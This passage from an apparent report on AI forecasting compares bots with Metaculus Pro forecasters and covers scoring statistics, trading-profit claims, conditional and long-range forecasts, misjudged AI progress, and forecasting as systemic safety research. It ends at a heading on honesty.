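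Most of the models in this analysis had simple prompts and no research tools. Systems from outside teams, many of which have such tools, added 0.004 on average, but this result depends heavily on a single round. The data also end in May 2026, the month Cassi submitted the system that later passed the superforecasters on market questions.

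## Tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, so its parity claim depends on an adjustment for question difficulty. FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus has run since the third quarter of 2024, needs no such adjustment because bots and Pro forecasters answer the same new questions at about the same time. Metaculus selects Pro forecasters for their strong records and clear explanations.

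### How FutureEval works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the season that ran from January to April 2026. The season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which ten Pros also answered. One question was about the average US gasoline price in April, and another was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May (it was).

Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question and let them see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Since the Pros could revise until the same deadline, both sides had access to nearly the same news.

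The main comparison is between a team of all ten Pros and a team of ten bots. On yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, because picking them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on those questions.

If a question resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

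100 × ln(bot team's probability of Yes / Pro team's probability of Yes).

If a question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities of No. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 10% chance and the Pros give it 5%. The bots score 100 × ln(0.90/0.95), or −5.4, if the event doesn't happen, and 100 × ln(0.10/0.05), or +69.3, if it does.

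A team that is slightly more cautious than its opponent will therefore lose many questions by a little and win a few by a lot. Something like this happened in spring 2026, when the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the Pros' average lead was only 1.25 points.

### Six seasons of results

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season with a Pro comparison. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true averages compatible with the results. The interval for summer 2026 is an estimate based on Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

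| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it about 59%.

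The last two intervals rule out a Pro lead as large as the average leads of early 2025, but they do not show that the teams are equal. The spring results are compatible with a Pro lead of almost 5 points or a bot lead of more than 2, and the summer results with a lead of about 6 points for either side. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0 and an interval of −4.1 to 2.1. The one-point change between spring and summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784), so it is not good evidence that the bots gained on the Pros.

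The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be chance. A different mix of questions could explain only a little of it. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worst in 2025, fell from 18% of the shared questions to 9%. If the bots had kept their 2025 scores on each type of question, the spring mix would have raised their average only from −20.0 to about −18.7.

The first four seasons are harder to interpret. Metaculus noted that a constant true score of −15 would fit all of them, so the apparent decline may have been noise. The bots were probably improving during this time, since Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot, which changed only slightly, fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 as stronger bots entered. The Pros may have improved as well. They told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. The first two seasons also had only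 yes/no questions, which suited the bots better.

This means that FutureEval's human standard can rise over time, unlike ForecastBench's, and that the bots compete against people who can use AI in their own research.

### Individual Pros and larger bot teams

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In spring 2026 nine did, and in summer 2026 four did. The Pros still took six of the top ten places that summer, against 274 bots. If the bots had been as good as the Pros, they would have taken nearly all the top places because there were so many more of them. The typical bot is therefore well behind the typical Pro, even though the best bots are close.

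The ranking slightly favours the Pros because it adds up points over all questions, and bots leave more of them unanswered. In spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions. It would have ranked fifth among the top 20 participants by average score, but it came 15th by total score. Ranking by total score is sensible, since a high average on fewer questions is more likely to be due to luck.

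Adding bots beyond the ten best made the team worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, and Metaculus found similar results for teams of two to ten. Performance declined as teams grew larger, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

Among people on Metaculus, by contrast, the whole crowd has been more accurate than its best few members. A likely reason is that people bring different evidence, while many bots run on the same few models and make the same mistakes. Many of the bots are also deliberately simple, including the dozens that Metaculus enters, some of which use old models.

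### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest held three times a year. According to a news report quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a bot from Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who compares bots with people, cautioned that the Cup had only 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs.

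In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called Laertes was leading with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places, though these standings were not final. In November, Alexander cited a September report in *The Economist* and wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans in the Cup. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

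De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close, largely because they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's electoral board. But de Neufville describes Cup results as more like exhibition matches than stringent head-to-head competitions.

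Success in one Cup is also a weak predictor of success in the next. Partway through the summer 2026 contest, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to about 40th.

### How many questions it takes

The spring 2026 interval implies that head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points from question to question. In the second quarter of 2025 it was about 42, and in summer 2026 it was about 32 if there were around 100 shared questions, as in earlier seasons. If the standard deviation is *σ* and the true average difference is *d*, a contest has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result with about

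*n* = 7.85 × *σ*² / *d*²

independent questions, using the usual 5% threshold. The table applies this to the two most recent spreads.

| True difference | Questions needed if *σ* = 18 | Questions needed if *σ* = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 80 |
| 5 points | 100 | 320 |
| 2 points | 640 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 8,000 |

One season of about 100 questions can therefore reliably detect a 5-point difference if the spread is as small as it was in spring. Detecting a 1-point difference would take at least eight years at three seasons a year, and both the bots and the Pros would change long before then. Asking the Pros more questions would be quicker, but their time is expensive.

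These figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose five questions all depend on whether two countries agree to a ceasefire. If the bots are too optimistic about an agreement, they will probably lose to the Pros on all five, so the questions together provide little more evidence than one would. In general, for groups of *m* questions whose scores have a correlation of *ρ* within each group, the number needed is larger by a factor of

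1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 300 questions are as informative as 100 independent ones. Correlated outcomes matter only if they make the differences between the teams' scores correlated across questions. For example, if both teams give the same forecasts on all five ceasefire questions, the differences are zero whatever the outcomes.

Metaculus gives some related questions less weight when it ranks the bots, but every question in the Pro comparison has full weight. If any of the 99 questions are related, the published interval would be too narrow. This effect is probably small because the questions were selected randomly from a wide range of topics.

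### Why gambling can win a contest

Correlated questions also reward gambling, as in the earlier coin-flip example. Suppose an election with even odds settles every question in a contest, and the forecaster with the lowest average Brier score wins. The table shows three possible forecasts of the same candidate's chance of winning.

| Forecast | Score if the candidate wins | Score if the candidate loses | Expected score |
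|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The forecaster who says 100% has by far the worst expected score but still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If five contestants each put 100% on a side chosen at random, the honest forecaster comes first only if all five are wrong, a chance of about 3%. Adding more such contestants makes that chance even smaller.

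Metaculus's logarithmic scores don't remove the incentive, because a contestant who only cares about finishing first may not mind a terrible score. Someone forecasting 99% on every question would still win whenever the favoured candidate won.

No single event settles all of the dozens of questions in FutureEval or the Cup, so one lucky bet is much less likely to decide first place there. Gambling can still affect the choice of the bot team, though to a lesser extent. Metaculus chooses the team on separate questions, but it draws the Pro questions at random from the same weekly batches, so one event can affect both sets. Bots that gambled correctly on that event could earn places in the team and then do well against the Pros for the same reason. Taking the median of ten bots limits the effect, unless several of them made the same bet.

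### Trading profits as evidence

Some AI forecasting companies cite their trading profits instead of contest results. Trading is a demanding test in one respect, because a forecaster who copies the market price earns nothing. A trader who buys a $1 contract for *m* dollars expects to gain *q* − *m*, where *q* is the true probability of the event. Consistent profits after fees would show that the trader has found mispriced contracts.

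Trading profits would not show that the trader forecasts better than the market on most questions, or better than a superforecaster. A trader can ignore every question on which the market seems right, while a contestant in FutureEval falls behind by skipping questions. Profits can also come from speed. A program that buys within seconds of an official announcement makes money because the price is slow to change, even if its forecasts are no better than those anyone else could make a few minutes later.

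Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the founder of the startup Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed so that rises and falls in the market cancel out. It also said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

The blog accepts these claims but attributes much of the profit to speed and diligence. A person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out how to bet on it, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the system had already made most of the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had entered the markets.

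A trader with no advantage is unlikely to make such profits by luck. At fair prices, they end up on average with the amount they started with, so their chance of multiplying it by *k* is at most 1/*k*, whatever their strategy. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, so the chance is at most 1 in 57,000. Even if 1,000 such traders had tried, the chance that at least one would succeed is below 2%.

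If the Kalshi story is accurate, luck alone is a poor explanation, and the system probably had an advantage over the market's prices. But the story is second-hand and comes from a company that sells forecasts. It does not include a record of the trades, any money added along the way, or the results of other accounts.

Smaller gains are easier to explain by luck. By the same rule, a trader with no advantage can have up to an 80% chance of finishing 25% ahead if they accept a 20% chance of losing everything. FutureSearch's portfolio probably took far less risk than that. Judging its result would require knowing how much risk it took and for how long.

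Selection bias makes all such reports look better than they should. The founders told their stories around the time of a prediction market conference, and people whose bots lost money had less reason to attend or to talk about their results. Dominus could correct for selection on ForecastBench because the losing entries were public, but nobody knows how many trading bots have failed.

Preseen's bot also beat every human to win Metaculus's Market Pulse competition, a public finance contest where the losing entries are visible. Astral Codex Ten concludes overall that the best bots may be very slightly better than the best people in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere. The FutureEval results from spring 2026 are loosely consistent with this. The bot team beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numeric questions and lost on the other types, but there were only 27 numeric questions.

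A trading record would be more convincing if the account's owner named it in advance, published every trade, and separated profits from forecasts held for days or weeks from profits made by reacting quickly to news. The record would also need to include many bets. Even a trader with a large advantage, who repeatedly pays 50 cents for contracts worth 55 cents, needs about 780 independent bets of equal size for an 80% chance of showing that the profit is not luck.

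## Conditional, long-range and AI-progress forecasts

A government deciding whether to require a vaccine needs one forecast of deaths with the requirement and another without it. It may also want to know the chance of a pandemic far worse than the last one, or what AI systems will be able to do in ten years. The tests in which AI systems matched top human forecasters provide little evidence of how well they can answer such questions. Most of the scored questions in ForecastBench and FutureEval are about whether a single event will happen, or what value a data series will have, within weeks or months.

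### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of an action

A conditional forecast, written *P*(B | A), gives the probability of event B if event A happens. Alexander imagines someone in 2025 asking whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A voter who took the answer as the effect of electing Democrats could be misled, because a bad economy in 2026 would make a Democratic win more likely and could also last into 2027.

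Suppose the economy in 2026 is equally likely to be weak or healthy, and the election has no effect on it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Economy in 2026 | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Healthy | 30% | 10% |

In 100 such cases, the Democrats win 55 times, 40 of them when the economy was already weak. The correct conditional forecast after a Democratic win is therefore (40 × 60% + 15 × 10%) / 55, or 46%. After a Republican win it is 21%. The forecasts differ by 25 points even though who wins has no effect on the outcome being forecast.

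A causal forecast gives the probability of a bad 2027 if someone changed the winner but nothing before the election. In this example, a forecaster can get it by comparing the two winners under the same 2026 economy. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad 2027 is 60% if the economy was weak and 10% if it was healthy, which averages to 35%.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. Ten yes/no background conditions have 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but a model could at a somewhat higher cost. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

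The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause. Adding conditions can also make the estimate worse. For example, if business confidence falls because of the election result, holding confidence fixed hides part of the election's effect.

Some companies already sell both kinds of forecast. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use a separate "decision" function when they control the condition, such as how much to fund a project. This distinction is right, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

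Conditional forecasts are hard to check because they can be scored only if their condition comes true. If a condition has a 10% chance, testers need about ten such questions for each one they can score, and a prediction market has to refund the trades on the other nine. Causal forecasts are even harder to check because, for example, nobody can observe the 2027 economy under both possible winners of an election.

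The evidence on conditional questions is limited. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the institute tested the models of the time and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant. Alexander gives no scores, and those models are now out of date. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought that current models were still worse than top superforecasters. They would not guess whether the models were better than the average smart person, but expected a new benchmark to measure this better within months.

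For causal forecasts, the institute plans to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing, and replay it as often as they like, whereas in the real world they can observe only one outcome, either with the change or without it. Suppose war breaks out in 400 of 1,000 replays without a treaty and in 300 of 1,000 with it. The treaty then lowers the chance of war by about 10 percentage points, give or take 4, and researchers can compare a model's causal forecast with that figure.

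Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be about the same size in the game as in reality. This is uncertain because a game has known rules and a complete record of its state, while many real forecasts go wrong because of a common cause nobody thought to include.

### Rare catastrophes

If the true chance of a catastrophe this year is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads raises the score by the same amount. But the error about the catastrophe matters much more to a government. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, its expected cost is $1 billion at 0.1% and $10 billion at 1%.

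Such an error barely changes a model's score on an ordinary benchmark. If 20 of a benchmark's 500 questions were about events like this, and a model made the tenfold error on all of them, its average score would worsen by about 0.000003. The leading AI system's lead over the market price on ForecastBench was several thousand times larger.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds an average penalty of 0.0067 under the logarithmic score, and forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.014. The Brier score adds 0.000081 in both cases. But when testers set a minimum probability of 0.1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% get the same logarithmic score.

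Testers could also score forecasts of rare events separately. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened, so seeing none would be fairly good evidence that 1% was too high. This might work for events like individual bank failures in normal times, but there are far too few independent cases to test forecasts of nuclear wars or worldwide pandemics this way.

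When events are rare, a forecasting contest can favor the worse forecaster for years. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. Until one happens, anyone who forecasts roughly 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. There is a 67% chance of 20 years without a catastrophe, so the forecaster who said roughly 0% would probably win a 20-year contest.

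### Questions decades away

People learn to forecast by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, but forecasts about 2050 can't be checked soon enough to learn from. There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Sempere quotes a 2015 passage by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Mellers. Tetlock wrote that in his earlier research, the accuracy of experts' predictions had declined toward chance by five years out. He saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious.

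A later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), found a Brier score of 0.07 for experts forecasting 25 years ahead, which Sempere calls not terrible. The score alone doesn't show skill, because slow-motion variables seldom change. If the events happened 7.5% of the time, giving every one of them a 7.5% chance would also have scored 0.07.

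One substitute for feedback is to practise on past events, which Sempere considers an imperfect shortcut. The knowledge cutoff makes this shortcut worse for language models, because a fair 25-year backtest needs a model trained only on text that is at least 25 years old. Such a model would have far less text to learn from than current ones.

Another substitute is to trust whoever does best on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* tried this with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who had forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of their near-term questions had resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

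Even a clear winner might not have been the better long-range forecaster. Sempere notes that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades. Forecasters who learned the rule from short-term questions may apply it to long-range ones without noticing.

A third approach is to chain forecasts. An organiser scores today's forecasters on how well they predict what another group will forecast about 2050 a year from now. That group can in turn be scored on predicting the next group's forecast. Forecasters get feedback every year instead of waiting until 2050, but only the last group is scored against the actual outcome. If all the groups share a mistaken assumption, the earlier ones score well by predicting that later ones will repeat the mistake. Consistency checks can't reveal such a mistake either.

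Paying people for accurate forecasts also works poorly for the most extreme outcomes. Nobody could collect a prize after human extinction. Sempere adds that forecasters have a reason to bet against AI bringing unimaginable wealth, because the prize would be worth little to them if that happened.

### The record on AI progress

AI progress is a useful test of longer-range forecasting because many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have now resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table includes Todd's own forecasts for two benchmarks, which were higher than most people's.

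| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult maths problems) | 32% solved (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% solved (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
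| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The seven Millennium Prize problems each carry a $1 million reward, and only one had been solved before 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at only 5%.

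It happened within months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

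Todd traces many of his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score that doubled from 2% to 4% keeps growing exponentially, it will later go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points would expect it to go from 10% to 12%.

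More formal methods had a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an analysis which found that two detailed models of AI timelines, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Tom Davidson, had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Effective compute combines training compute with gains from better algorithms.

### Whether the misses show a systematic fault

Some of the experts Alexander mentions see no problem to explain. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so the Millennium Prize miss alone proves little. The other misses add less evidence than their number suggests, because one factor, the overall pace of AI research, may have caused them all. Todd's first explanation suggests that something like this happened.

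Other forecasts were about right or too fast. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists had forecast 32 milestones, and judged that they had got the pace "just right" overall. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

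The best argument that forecasters are systematically biased is Alexander's observation that they have underestimated AI every year. Errors in separate years are more independent than several errors in the same year, although the same people may have kept the same cautious assumption. On balance, the evidence suggests a systematic bias towards underestimating technical progress in 2025 and 2026. It doesn't show that the bias extends to AI's social effects, or that it will continue now that forecasters know about it.

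Forecasters can also overcorrect. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI mostly earned them by extending technical trends, and that politics, geopolitics and the economy increasingly determine how AI develops. The technical predictions in one well-known 2021 scenario held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

### Predicting training runs

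Forecasting AI progress is easier at the scale of a single training run, where the outcome arrives in hours or weeks. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. The skill score measures how much a forecast reduces the error compared with repeating the last observed value. If that baseline is off by 0.10, a skill of 0.66 corresponds to an error of about 0.034.

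| Runs | Best language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss curves (the model's error during training) | 0.66 | 0.62 for the best curve-fitting method |
| Noisy reward curves in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 for the best curve-fitting method |

The best models therefore clearly beat repeating the last value on both. Every method lost most of its skill on runs that hobbyists and others had posted online with few recorded points, and none could reliably predict which runs would fail.

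Showing a model examples of related runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while a programming environment and literature search added little. In a separate experiment, two of the strongest models read descriptions of code changes that took effect only after the visible part of the curve. They ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly, compared with 46% accuracy for picking whichever run was ahead.

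Zhao and colleagues also tried forecasting the progress curves of AI research agents, which record how an agent's best result improves as it tries new ideas. Given all the runs on each task, a model could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come. For a single agent's run, it did no better than repeating the last value. A loss curve usually falls smoothly, but an agent's result may stay flat for hours and then jump when an idea works. The Millennium Prize forecast was more like predicting an agent's result than predicting a loss curve.

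### How much better than people a forecaster could be

The best AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best people, and Daniel Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that they have very little room left to improve. He compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans in the next couple of years. His evidence is a 2010 study he co-wrote, which compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football and baseball results, and on film revenues. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films.

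Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even and games unpredictable. Prediction markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 in Brier score on sports, while Metaculus's Pro forecasters beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. The difference shows that geopolitical questions are easier on average, partly because some have obvious answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. It doesn't show that anyone could do much better than the Pros.

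Reeves and his co-authors anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They repeated their analysis on only the football games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing record, which made up 37% of the total. The markets still had only a small advantage.

Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will far surpass top humans at forecasting, and uses three analogies to estimate the ceiling on forecasting skill. On his scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. The last column shows the average probability that a forecaster at each ceiling would give to an event that the market prices at 50% and that does happen.

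| Assumed size of AI's lead over the best people | Ceiling | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As large as prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as chess programs' lead over grandmasters | 85 | 62% |

These gains can be converted to Brier scores. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability *p* assigns the actual outcome an average probability of *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), and has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). Averages of 54%, 56% and 62% therefore correspond to scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market. Even under the chess analogy, most of the uncertainty remains. Alexander describes the underlying numbers as rough and partly guessed, and forecasting may not resemble any of the three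 cases.

The disagreement is about how much of today's error anyone could remove. Even a forecaster who states the true probability *q* has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). But *q* depends on what the forecaster could know. A better understanding of the causes can move *q* towards 0% or 100%, so we can't infer the lowest achievable error from past scores.

How much expertise can improve a forecast probably depends on the question. Alexander suggests that someone who fully understood both AI and economics might know almost everything needed to say whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Reeves thinks most things people want to predict are more like a game between two top teams, where even an excellent forecaster can do little better than give the favourite a 60% chance.

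## The case for automated forecasting as safety research

The argument for counting automated forecasting as AI safety research is that it could help people make better decisions about AI. More accurate predictions do not make the model itself safer. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into four areas. Three concern AI systems themselves: making them robust, monitoring them for hazards, and aligning them with human values. The fourth, systemic safety, concerns the setting in which people use them. It includes using AI to defend computer networks and to improve the decisions of political and military leaders through forecasting.

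### The argument from institutions

The argument has five steps:

1. Reliable AI systems are still dangerous if the institutions in charge of them make bad decisions. Nuclear weapons worked dependably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to disaster several times.
2. The most important decisions come in crises, when leaders have little time and are very uncertain.
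3. Forecasts already inform many decisions by governments and military commanders.
4. Machines could forecast better than people because they can take in more information, work faster, consider several perspectives and avoid partisanship.
5. Better forecasts would therefore make rash decisions and accidental escalation less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the approach speculative, and the evidence for the steps is uneven.

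The nuclear example supports the first step well. Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that mistaken beliefs matter even more with AI. Almost nobody in power wants AI to take over, so he thinks a takeover would most likely happen because people had underestimated the risk. His estimate of the chance of a takeover would fall by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. But accurate beliefs may not be enough when companies or countries compete. A company that correctly expects a 5% chance of disaster may still go ahead if it thinks a rival will take the same risk anyway.

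Speed and cost are the best-supported parts of the fourth step. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI systems of similar accuracy can answer almost any question on demand. The claim about partisanship has less support, because proper scoring rules penalise political bias only on questions that resolve. Finnveden suggests that groups with different political affiliations could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge.

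Crises are a harder case. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a situation where better advice could matter most. President Kennedy needed to know how the Soviet Union would respond to a blockade or an air strike. Answering that required causal forecasts about a situation with almost no precedents, and much of the evidence was secret. The standard benchmarks contain few questions like this.

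Hendrycks and colleagues propose testing systems on pivotal historical events, using only data from before each event. Testing a system on the Cuban missile crisis, for example, would require a model trained only on text from before October 1962.

### A decision that turns on a probability

Suppose a regulator can make a developer spend three months improving a new model's safeguards before release. The delay would cost $200 million. Without it, attackers would have a probability *p* of using the model to shut down a power grid, causing $10 billion of damage. The better safeguards would halve *p*. These numbers are invented.

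The delay is worthwhile if the damage it prevents, on average, is more than its cost:

*p* × 0.5 × $10 billion > $200 million,

which means that *p* must be above 4%.

| Chance of an attack without the delay | Average damage prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | $87.5 million | Release now |
| 3% | $150 million | Release now |
| 8% | $400 million | Delay |

Now suppose the regulator's experts give 3% for every new model, and that this is right on average. A better forecaster can identify the one model in five that has an 8% chance of causing an attack, while the others have a 1.75% chance. With only the experts' forecast, the regulator never orders a delay. With the better forecasts, it delays one model in five and gains $200 million each time, or $40 million per model on average. The expected Brier score improves by only 0.0006, which most benchmarks could not detect.

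The better forecasts are valuable only because 8% is above the threshold and 3% is below it. If the delay cost $2 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and neither forecaster would ever change the decision. General estimates of the value of accuracy can therefore mislead. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who reasons that because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, making forecasts of individual strategies one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. The extra accuracy would be worth that much only if it changed what governments decided.

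The regulator also needs conditional and causal forecasts, the two harder kinds discussed earlier. The chance of an attack if the model is released now is a conditional forecast, and the claim that better safeguards would halve that chance is a causal one.

### Questions nobody has asked

The regulator in this example already knew to ask about power grids. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose advisory systems that would raise questions people have not thought of. Such a system might point out a new source of risk, find similar past situations, identify who would be affected, or suggest other options and their trade-offs.

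Zou and colleagues consider identifying overlooked dangers more important than forecasting for reducing risk. Forecasting tournaments mostly refine probabilities for events that people already consider fairly likely. When nobody has thought about a danger, people implicitly give it a probability near zero, perhaps one in ten million, when the right figure might be one in ten. Zou and colleagues estimate that correcting such an error provides orders of magnitude more information than refining a forecast by a few percentage points.

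The logarithmic score supports this. If the true probability is 10%, forecasting one in ten million adds an average penalty of 1.29, while forecasting 50% when the truth is 52% adds only 0.0008. The two errors differ less in their effect on expected damage. If both events would do equal harm, correcting the first forecast changes the expected damage by 10% of that harm, five times the 2% change from correcting the second.

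Some people who have tried to bring forecasting into government report a demand for this kind of help. In the essay *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former UK Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, writes that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. People who had built AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, told the adviser that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

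However, skill at raising good questions is much harder to measure than skill at forecasting. Researchers can score a forecast when the question resolves, but they have no such score for a warning about an overlooked danger, especially if people act on the warning and the danger never appears. Language models can already write usable forecasting questions, but they usually start from news articles, so somebody is already paying attention to the topic.

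### Forecasting as a test of honesty

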